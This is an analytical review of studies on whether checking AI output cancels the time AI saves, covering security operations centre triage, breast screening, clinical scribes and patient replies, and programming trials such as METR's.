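About 12 of every 100 reported emails in Microsoft's sample were malicious. An analyst without AI would read 100 such emails in just under four hours and find nine or ten of the malicious ones. If the agent makes no mistakes, an analyst under the resolve-benign rule would read only the 12 malicious emails, take a little over half an hour and confirm ten or eleven. By Bono's exact calculation, the analyst with AI finds 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

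Applying the rule to the blind group's answers shows that about 83% of the productivity gain comes from removing the supposedly harmless emails from analysts' work. The other 17% comes from showing analysts the verdicts and reasons for the remaining emails.

The 6.5 also assumes an agent that is always right. It was right on all 93 emails in the sample, but only 11 of those were malicious, and Microsoft's own larger samples point to about 80%. Precision in the next table is the share of emails called malicious that really were, and recall is the share of malicious emails caught:

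| | Control group, no AI | Rule with a perfect agent | Rule with an 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Malicious emails found per minute, relative to control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Precision is perfect in the middle column because, in this set-up, the agent raises no false alarms and people see only the emails it flags, so they cannot mistake a harmless email for a malicious one. If a fifth of reported emails are malicious and the agent is 80% accurate, the productivity gain falls to 3.1 times.

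The effect on missed attacks is less reassuring than Bono suggests. Recall was 70% with the 80% agent and 79% without AI. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono puts the difference at four percentage points, finds it statistically insignificant and concludes that the productivity gains do not weaken protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real drop, and four points is more than the three-point change, either way, that Bono gives as an example of an acceptable one. The rule also limits recall to 80%, however careful the analysts are, if the agent closes a fifth of the malicious emails before analysts see them.

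The aware group caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, so they agreed with the agent less than Bono's defense of the rule implies. Bono argues that people add little by reading cleared emails because they mostly agree with the agent. The group spent about 36 minutes reading the 20 cleared emails in each queue, which works out to a little over an hour per attack caught, compared with about four minutes per attack among the flagged emails. Whether an hour is too long depends on how much damage a successful phishing email can do. The control group, which saw no verdicts, caught 83% of the same attacks, so people may add more when they read cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdicts.

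Phishing reports also contain an unusually high share of real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. A similar rule would save even more reading there, but an analyst who checked the cleared alerts would find a mistake far less often than the trial's participants did.

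### Longer investigations

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, tested AI on investigations that take an hour or more, compared with the two or three minutes it takes to judge an email. In July and August 2025, it randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of security operations center (SOC) work to investigate two escalated alerts, either by hand or with an agent made by Dropzone AI. One alert concerned access to files in Amazon's cloud storage. The other showed failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords.

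The time saved was large in both. Dropzone AI gives the averages in minutes, which match the percentages that the Alliance published. The accuracy figures are less settled. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) and Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) agree on the results with AI but not on the results without it:

| | Storage alert | Login alert |
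|---|---|---|
| Average time with AI | 58 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average time by hand | 105 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Accuracy with AI | 97% | 85% |
| Accuracy by hand, Cloud Security Alliance | 68% | 63% |
| Accuracy by hand, Virtualization Review | 86% | 81% |

By the Alliance's figures, AI raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on the storage alert and 22 on the login alert. By Virtualization Review's figures, the gains were 11 and 4 points. The Alliance's press release swaps the Alliance's two figures, giving 22% for the storage alert and 29% for the login alert. AI users were more accurate in all these accounts, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

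Accuracy here meant recognising whether the case needed further action. The published results do not separate cases where the agent was right from cases where it was wrong, so they cannot show whether analysts would have caught its mistakes. Participants in both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review treats this as a sign that AI did not create false assurance. People working by hand were just as confident but got more answers wrong, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

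The Cloud Security Alliance also argues that AI protects analysts from fatigue. It scored the completeness of each investigation against seven expected steps. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% for people working manually and by 16% for those using AI. The two alerts were different problems, so the drop may partly reflect a harder second case. Two investigations are also a short test of fatigue for people who may handle dozens of alerts in a shift.

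Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project. The Alliance says that its own researchers analysed the data and that the company did not influence the content.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

Trials measure performance on chosen cases, while the field study by Banstola and colleagues shows what analysts do with an AI agent's drafts when they have to sign the final report. The researchers compared 108 of the agent's drafts with the reports analysts filed between late April and the end of July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three supplied 100 of the tickets. Using the agent was voluntary, and the SOC's managers offered it only to experienced staff, who were more likely to notice errors.

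Analysts reused at least part of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%) and kept it word for word on 35 of them. They kept its verdict on 67% and its recommended action on 69%. Most either kept nearly all of a draft or wrote their own report from scratch. They seldom argued with the agent, and they sent it a message after the opening request on only 17 tickets.

Analysts sometimes reused the agent's draft but rejected its recommendation. On 34 tickets, the analyst deleted the action the agent had proposed and filed the report without one, often leaving the rest of the draft almost unchanged. Banstola and colleagues found no ticket on which an analyst added an action or proposed a stronger one.

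The changes to verdicts went mostly in the same direction:

| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | What the analyst filed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 benign |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 benign, 12 uncertain, 2 malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 malicious, 1 uncertain, 7 benign |

Analysts accepted every draft that labeled an alert benign. They may have been right each time, since most alerts are harmless. But the records would also show agreement if the draft and the analyst had both missed an attack, and in the phishing trial, people were least likely to catch the agent's errors when it reported that nothing was wrong.

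Local knowledge explains many of the changes to uncertain verdicts. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved alerts about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a service looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university, where students run their own devices. The agent had no tool for looking up this context.

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's statements of uncertainty. An analyst who knows that the traffic is normal has good reason to do this, but a colleague can't tell from the filed report that the evidence alone was inconclusive. The report would look the same if the analyst had just wanted it to be tidy.

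Of the seven outright conflicts, in which the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign, one was a clear mistake by the agent. It reported a malware sample as being on the computer under investigation, when the alert had cited the sample only as background. The researchers regard the other six as judgment calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the suspicious traffic, and the agent and analyst differed over what to call a failed attack.

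On another ticket, the agent invented a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take such cases as evidence that their analysts stayed vigilant. The cases show that the analysts caught some errors, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the number of errors they missed is unknown.

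### Screenshots as evidence

At first, the agent reported the results of its lookups as text. The text was accurate, but analysts were unwilling to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. The analysts were used to attaching screenshots from the original services to their own reports. On 28 May the researchers changed the agent so that its drafts included a screenshot of each page it had consulted.

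Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the four weeks before the change and on 105 afterwards. They kept at least some of its screenshots on 95 of those 105 tickets. In the last four weeks of the study, the agent handled 48% of the SOC's tickets.

Banstola and colleagues' explanation is that analysts can easily verify a screenshot. A language model can falsely state that a service flagged an address, and an analyst can't detect the error without repeating the lookup. A separate program takes the screenshot from the service's page, and the model can't alter it because it handles only text, so the analyst can confirm the claim at a glance. The screenshot doesn't show that the agent looked up the right address or searched everywhere it should have, and on 51 tickets analysts added their own screenshots.

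The researchers watched attitudes change when the screenshots arrived, which supports their account, but the numbers are weaker support. The typical share of a draft that reached the final report rose from 50% to 97%, but three tickets are far too few for a reliable comparison. Even a report that an analyst writes from scratch scores about 50% on this measure, because it mentions the same addresses and devices. Analysts were also getting used to the agent and writing their own standing instructions for it, and in July the researchers revised its default report layout. The share that reached the final report was 98% for drafts that followed an analyst's own instructions, compared with 70% for drafts that used the original default layout.

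### Why the time saving is uncertain

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They could measure how long a ticket took with the agent, from loading it to closing it, but the SOC had no record of when analysts began a ticket by hand. The comparison therefore relies on what the analysts remembered:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with AI | Own estimate by hand |
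|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The figures suggest that A2 and A3 saved time. A5 may have saved or lost time, depending on how many of the 19 tickets were complex. A5 nevertheless told the researchers that the agent saved ten minutes per ticket, and the 30% to 50% range is based partly on such statements.

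The errors could make the AI look either worse or better than it is. The measured times include interruptions, such as another alert or the end of a shift, so the real working time with the agent was probably shorter. But analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked the ones it handled best. People who find a tool useful also use it more, so the three heaviest users are a poor guide to what the average analyst would save. The researchers had built the agent and worked beside the people judging it, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

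A2 also said the agent left more time to examine a ticket in depth, and later told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That is strong evidence that A2 found the agent useful, and also a reason to check the results independently.

Elastic, a software company, describes the opposite outcome in its own security operations center. Its AI agents added a long summary to every case, but were right only about 60% of the time when they had little context. Analysts stopped reading the summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the alert themselves. Elastic sells security software that uses AI, so it had little reason to exaggerate this failure.

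### Records from live operations

Before agents could investigate alerts, analysts mostly used language models as chat assistants. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Explaining or writing computer commands accounted for 31% of queries, writing and editing text for 22%, and code for 11%. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

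Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and explanations so that they can decide for themselves. That may be true, but the analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for more than that. It had no access to the company's systems, and the rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so it could seldom have had enough information to judge an alert. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day to more than 30, although one person sent about 600 of the queries. The study, which eSentire helped to fund, did not measure speed or accuracy. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind it, plans to examine productivity in a follow-up with two years of data.

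In a Microsoft study of live work, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted the company's Security Copilot assistant with 88 similar ones that did not, using records of more than 95,000 incidents. By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents about 30% faster relative to the others. The difference was not statistically significant in the first two months and only just reached the usual threshold in the third.

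Bono and colleagues, all at Microsoft, say they cannot show that Copilot caused the improvement. An organisation that bought Copilot may have received a larger budget and hired more analysts at the same time. Organisations that expected the greatest benefit were also the most likely to buy it. The study measured how quickly analysts closed incidents, so an analyst who wrongly dismissed an attack in five minutes would have improved the result.

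### The shortage of independent trials

Few researchers have tested these systems with working analysts. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from real operations. Most of the studies tested software on public datasets or in simulations, which can measure a model's accuracy but not how people use its advice.

Newer work has only begun to fill the gap. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared ways of explaining AI advice to 24 people but had no group working without AI. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a trial with 40 participants as future work.

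The two trials that compared analysts with and without AI both involved the company selling the product. They show that AI can shorten long investigations and reduce false alarms on the cases they used. The resolve-benign gain is calculated from trial data, and some of it would remain even if the agent were less accurate. The savings at the university and among Copilot's customers are plausible, but a fair test would time analysts on similar alerts with and without AI, and have someone else reinvestigate a sample of the alerts they closed.

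## Does AI lighten or add to clinicians' work?

AI lightens clinicians' work most when it removes a whole task. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists using AI made 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Tools that draft text save less. AI-written notes of consultations save doctors between nothing and about 20 minutes a day, and AI-drafted replies to patients add about as much reading time as they save in writing. AI advice on treatment can improve doctors' answers, but in one randomised trial it also added about two minutes to each case.

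### Replacing a second reading in breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because a single reader misses some cancers. Nearly all mammograms are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The Swedish government and cancer organisations paid for the trial, unlike the vendor-backed trials in security.

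Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the steps in the AI group:

1. The AI system analyses the images and gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. An examination that scores 1 to 9 goes to one radiologist, and one that scores 10 goes to two. If the AI fails to produce a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.
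3. The radiologist sees the score but first reads the images without any marks from the AI. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then turns on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for further tests or refers the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

The AI also flags scores in roughly the top 1%. The researchers told radiologists to recall women with flagged scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

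Only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10, so more than nine in ten had a single reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the effect on workload and on the cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, add the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years:

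| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. The extra cancers came with almost no extra false alarms.

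Interval cancers are the closest measure of missed cancers, although some of these tumours were probably not visible at screening. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading stays within that limit, but doesn't establish that AI-supported reading misses fewer cancers.

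The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, while the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Many of the others would presumably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity without helping the woman. It is somewhat reassuring that 53 of the 76 extra cancers Hernström and colleagues report were invasive, mostly small ones, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

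### Readings saved and hours saved

The MASAI researchers counted readings but did not time them. For the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour and estimated that AI saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work. At the same speed, the 48,444 readings saved in the full trial would take about 970 hours. The real saving may be smaller, because turning on the AI's marks adds a step and a radiologist who knows that nobody else will look may read more slowly. In the AI group, 3.8% of examinations went to a consensus meeting, compared with 3.7% in the other group, although the researchers had worried that anxious single readers would refer more cases.

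The AI's scores put the second reader where most of the cancers were. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, Lång and colleagues found this distribution:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

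These figures include only cancers that radiologists found, and the radiologists knew the scores. They may have looked less carefully at low-scoring images, which would make the AI's sorting appear better than it is. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to have some influence, expecting low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and high scores to make them less likely to overlook a cancer. The trial's overall results suggest that this worked, but the researchers warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time.

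Radiologists still read all the low-scoring images. At 50 examinations an hour, they spent about 100 hours on these images for each cancer they found in them. Microsoft's phishing agent closes emails it classifies as harmless without a person reading them, so its users save more time but lose a second chance to catch mistakes.

MASAI's results may not fully apply to other hospitals. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

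### Drafting replies to patients

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through hospital websites and apps. Some record systems now use a language model to draft the reply, which a clinician can edit and send, or discard. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) compared the time clinicians took with and without a draft. It counted a draft as used if at least 10% of it matched the final reply, a low bar that a heavily rewritten draft could pass:

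| Median time | Started from a blank page | Used the draft | Mostly discarded the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before acting | 34 seconds | 53 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Writing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds | 171 seconds |

Clinicians who used the AI draft spent 14 seconds less writing but 19 seconds more reading, and their total time did not differ significantly from starting with a blank page. Those who discarded most of the draft spent the extra time reading with little benefit. Because clinicians chose how to use each draft, some of the differences between these groups may reflect the kinds of message they were answering.

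Tai-Seale and colleagues found similar results in a study with a separate control group. They examined 10,679 replies, comparing doctors who received drafts from GPT-4 with others who did not yet have them or never received them. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (2025), doctors with drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent significantly longer messages. They tended to keep the AI's pleasantries, which needed the least checking, and rewrite the substance.

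Longer replies may also use up some of the time that drafts save. In the timing study, clinicians spent a median of 43 seconds writing short replies that used a draft and 145 seconds writing long ones.

Clinicians have good reason to edit the drafts. The systematic review also covers a simulated test in which eye specialists judged 54% to 90% of GPT-4's answers to patients' messages appropriate, depending on the subspecialty. Most of the rest gave unsuitable advice, contained errors or left out information. Newer models probably do better. These figures describe drafts before anyone has checked them, and neither they nor the timings show how many mistakes reached patients.

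*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Most used simulated messages or real ones with identifying details removed. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they did use and saved time only in some places. Many still felt less burdened, perhaps because correcting a draft is easier than starting a reply, even when both take the same time.

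### Writing the notes of a consultation

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the medical record. The doctor reviews, corrects and signs it. Randomised trials have found modest time savings with some products but not others.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to write notes with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with a competing tool called Nabla, or in their usual way. Over two months, doctors assigned to Nabla reduced the time they spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. Those assigned to DAX showed no significant change.

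The average saving per note was small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from four and a half minutes, with the AI scribe Nabla, and by 18 seconds in the control group. This 23-second difference is averaged over all visits, but doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of them. If the whole difference came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds on each.

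*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) reported a similar figure. Doctors spent about 73 seconds less on documentation when they used a scribe, after adjustment for differences between patients. The study was observational, so the doctors may have chosen the scribe for visits where it worked best.

A second randomised trial found a larger daily time saving. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) covers 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin who received an AI scribe in three waves, in random order. Their time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. After-hours work also appeared to fall, but once the researchers removed the most extreme measurements, the estimated drop was about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant. The participants had all volunteered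 to use the tool and used it for most of their notes, which may explain why they saved more time than the UCLA doctors.

### Where the saved time goes

AI scribes can save clinicians time on notes without shortening their working day. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 minutes less on documentation but only 13.4 minutes less in the electronic health record as a whole. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly, and they saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

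Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work, including checking notes for accuracy. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. The two estimates are also imprecise enough that the 2.6-minute gap could be due to chance. Most of the clinicians had chosen to adopt the scribe, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026) compared simulated primary care visits with and without an AI scribe. Documentation took up 36.3% of a visit without the scribe and 11.2% with it. However, the visits were not significantly shorter overall, and clinicians spent additional time reviewing and editing the AI's notes.

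Checking may also take less time as clinicians get used to a tool. At Providence, an American health system, the time clinicians spent on documentation after hours fell only some time after they received a scribe. According to AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI*, the researchers think clinicians first stayed late to check the notes and then needed less time for this. If so, the clinicians may have learned which parts of a note need attention or become less careful, and both would look the same in time records.

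The scribe trials measured time much better than they measured errors. UCLA doctors said in surveys that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and they reported one mild safety event. Such surveys count only the errors doctors noticed. Doctors can spot a false statement fairly easily by comparing the note with their memory of the visit, but an omission is harder to spot because nothing in the note reminds them of what is missing.

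The Wisconsin team went further and scored a random sample of 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. However, a language model did the scoring, and the averages don't show how many notes contained a dangerous mistake or whether the practitioner caught it. The team points out that the vendor can update the scribe without warning, so it may not behave in week 15 as it did in week 2. Practitioners may then have to relearn how far to trust it. The team therefore tested for sudden changes in how practitioners used the tool and wrote their notes, over rolling two-week periods.

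Doctors can benefit from an AI scribe even when it saves them little time. In the UCLA trial, doctors in both AI groups reported a lower task load and less burnout than the control group, although note-writing time hardly changed for those using DAX. The doctors knew which tool they had, which could have influenced their answers, and Lukac and colleagues say larger trials need to confirm the findings. Similarly, in ISC2's survey of security professionals, many reported spending more time checking AI output but feeling less stress. Editing a draft may be less tiring than listening and typing at once.

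### Advising on diagnosis and treatment

A doctor who gets AI advice about a diagnosis or treatment still has to understand the case and reach a decision, and also has to read and weigh the AI's answer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise three randomised trials that compared doctors using AI with doctors using conventional resources.

In the earliest study, from 2024, Goh and colleagues gave doctors access to GPT-4 for diagnostic cases. Access did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. This suggests that the doctors did not know when to follow its advice or how to question it.

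The second trial, which Goh and colleagues published in 2025, covered decisions about patient care, such as what to do next, where several answers may be defensible. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took about 119 seconds longer per case. The extra time may have been worthwhile if it improved the patient's care. But if the result carried over from test cases to a clinic, a doctor who consulted the AI on 15 patients a day would need about half an hour more.

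Unlike most studies of drafting tools, the trial measured the quality of the answers as well as the time taken. But Bokov and colleagues note that doctors working with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Similarly, human review did not increase the number of attacks caught in Bono's phishing trial. Both tests may undervalue the human contribution. The doctors were given facts that a researcher had already collected and written down, whereas in practice a doctor has to examine the patient, decide which questions to ask and notice when an answer doesn't fit.

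A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared using AI for a first opinion in diagnosis with using it for a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnostic performance compared with conventional resources, but doctors and AI together again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the doctor's affects workload, even if both orders improve accuracy. A second opinion can't save much time, because the doctor has already worked through the case and must then decide whether to change the answer. A first opinion can save time by giving the doctor a list of possibilities to start from. But it can also steer the doctor towards the AI's answer, and wrong advice has made clinicians less accurate in other experiments. A second opinion is a useful check because the doctor has already judged the case independently.

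Bokov and colleagues also cite reviews from 2026 that combined many such trials. On several measures of diagnosis, clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, but the size of the gain varied widely and many of the trials were at risk of bias. The trials with GPT-4 tested a model that is now several generations old. A better model should improve the advice, but doctors will still need time to read it.

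Doctors were getting advice from computers long before language models. Electronic prescribing systems warn about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and clinicians override most of these alerts. Many overrides are sensible, because the doctor already knows about the interaction and is monitoring the patient. But someone who dismisses irrelevant warnings all day can easily dismiss a serious one too. The alerts save the prescriber no work, so each unnecessary one only adds to it, much as a false alarm does in a SOC.

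### Why the effects on workload differ

The effect on workload depends on how much work the AI removes and how much it adds. In MASAI, the AI removed one radiologist's reading from most examinations. The remaining radiologist would have read the images anyway, so checking the AI added only a look at the score and, for some images, the marks. An AI-drafted reply saves some typing, but the clinician still has to read the patient's message, work out the answer and compare it with the draft. AI advice removes no work unless the doctor stops working out an answer independently.

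Time savings also depend on what the reviewer already knows. A doctor checking an AI scribe's note took part in the conversation it describes, but an analyst checking an AI agent's report on a security alert has usually seen none of the evidence and has to look it up. The modest savings from AI scribes may therefore be hard to match in a SOC.

MASAI could save so many readings because two people had been reading each mammogram. Most security alerts have one reader at most. Removing that reading saves at least as much time, but then nobody is there to catch the AI's mistakes.

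The kind of task may also explain part of the difference. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, distinguishes open-ended reasoning from tasks in which the system flags findings in images or during procedures. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. A mammography system is used for one narrow question, and a biopsy can confirm whether a suspicious finding is cancer, whereas a treatment plan or a reply to a patient can be wrong in many more ways.

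But how AI is used also affects workload within breast screening, so the task can't be the whole explanation. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists read every examination with AI support. On ordinary mammograms, they found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in an earlier group screened without AI. Their workload did not fall, because the AI did not replace either reader.

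## Does checking cancel the time AI saves in programming, law and research?

Checking uses up part of the time AI saves in all three fields, but probably not all of it. Programmers were slower with the AI tools of early 2025 and are probably faster with later ones, though much of the checking has passed to the colleagues who review their code. In law, AI has saved time in studies where it pointed to evidence the reader already had. It saves less when a lawyer has to look up and read every case it cites. Scientists estimate that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, but no study has confirmed that figure by timing their work.

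### A trial that found a slowdown

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, ran the best-known trial of AI in programming between February and June 2025. The tools it tested are now several generations old, so its result is not a guide to the present. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. Its 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

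| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The researchers labelled screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. When developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

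Checking can explain only part of the slowdown. A task that took an hour by hand would have taken about 71 minutes with AI, including six minutes of reviewing and cleaning up. Without those six minutes, it would still have taken about 65. The developers also spent time writing instructions for the AI, including instructions for code they then threw away.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. These developers knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and old, with many unwritten conventions. A programmer starting a small project, or working in unfamiliar code, had more to gain from AI even then.

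### Why the same data give 19% or 24%

METR published the times for each task. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% exactly and then got 24% from the same tasks with a different average.

The 19% comes from a geometric mean, which averages proportional changes, so a task that takes twice as long cancels out one that takes half as long. The 24% compares total hours. If three tasks each take 60 minutes by hand, but take 30, 60 and 120 minutes with AI, the geometric mean shows no change, while the total rises by 17%, from 180 minutes to 210.

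Something similar happened in the trial, where times varied more with AI than without it. Lijo measured the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times as 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the ratio of total hours is 1.19 × e^((0.66² − 0.60²)/2), or about 1.23, which accounts for most of the gap.

The 19% describes a typical task, while the 24% is the better figure for someone paying for the hours. Becker and colleagues also reported a raw difference of 34%, which is too high because random assignment happened to put longer tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that, without AI, those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes and the others 106.

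All of these figures are uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers. METR's range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, but a more cautious method that Lijo prefers for small samples gives a range that just includes zero. The trial also can't show how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. The data are consistent with AI having saved time on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

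### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

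METR believes the true saving is larger, because developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

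The same thing probably happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The 19% figure may therefore overstate the slowdown across all the developers' work.

The choice of average also affects the follow-up's estimate. Lijo puts the time saving for returning developers at 25% instead of 18% when it is calculated from total hours. The follow-up is enough reason to stop quoting the slowdown as current, but it is too weak to establish how large the saving is.

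Both trials timed the developer, including any corrections after a colleague's review. They did not time the colleague.

### More code for colleagues to review

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before it is merged into the shared code. Coding agents have made pull requests much quicker to produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

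The company came close to the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing with use. The extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. Working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Each reviewer's load also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the share that later needed fixes.

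So checking did not cancel the gain at this company, by the company's own measure, but this may be partly because people checked each change less closely. An approval without comment can mean that the code was good or that the reviewer skimmed it. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound on what others can expect.

Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted programming compared the two periods:

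| Problem in code review | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
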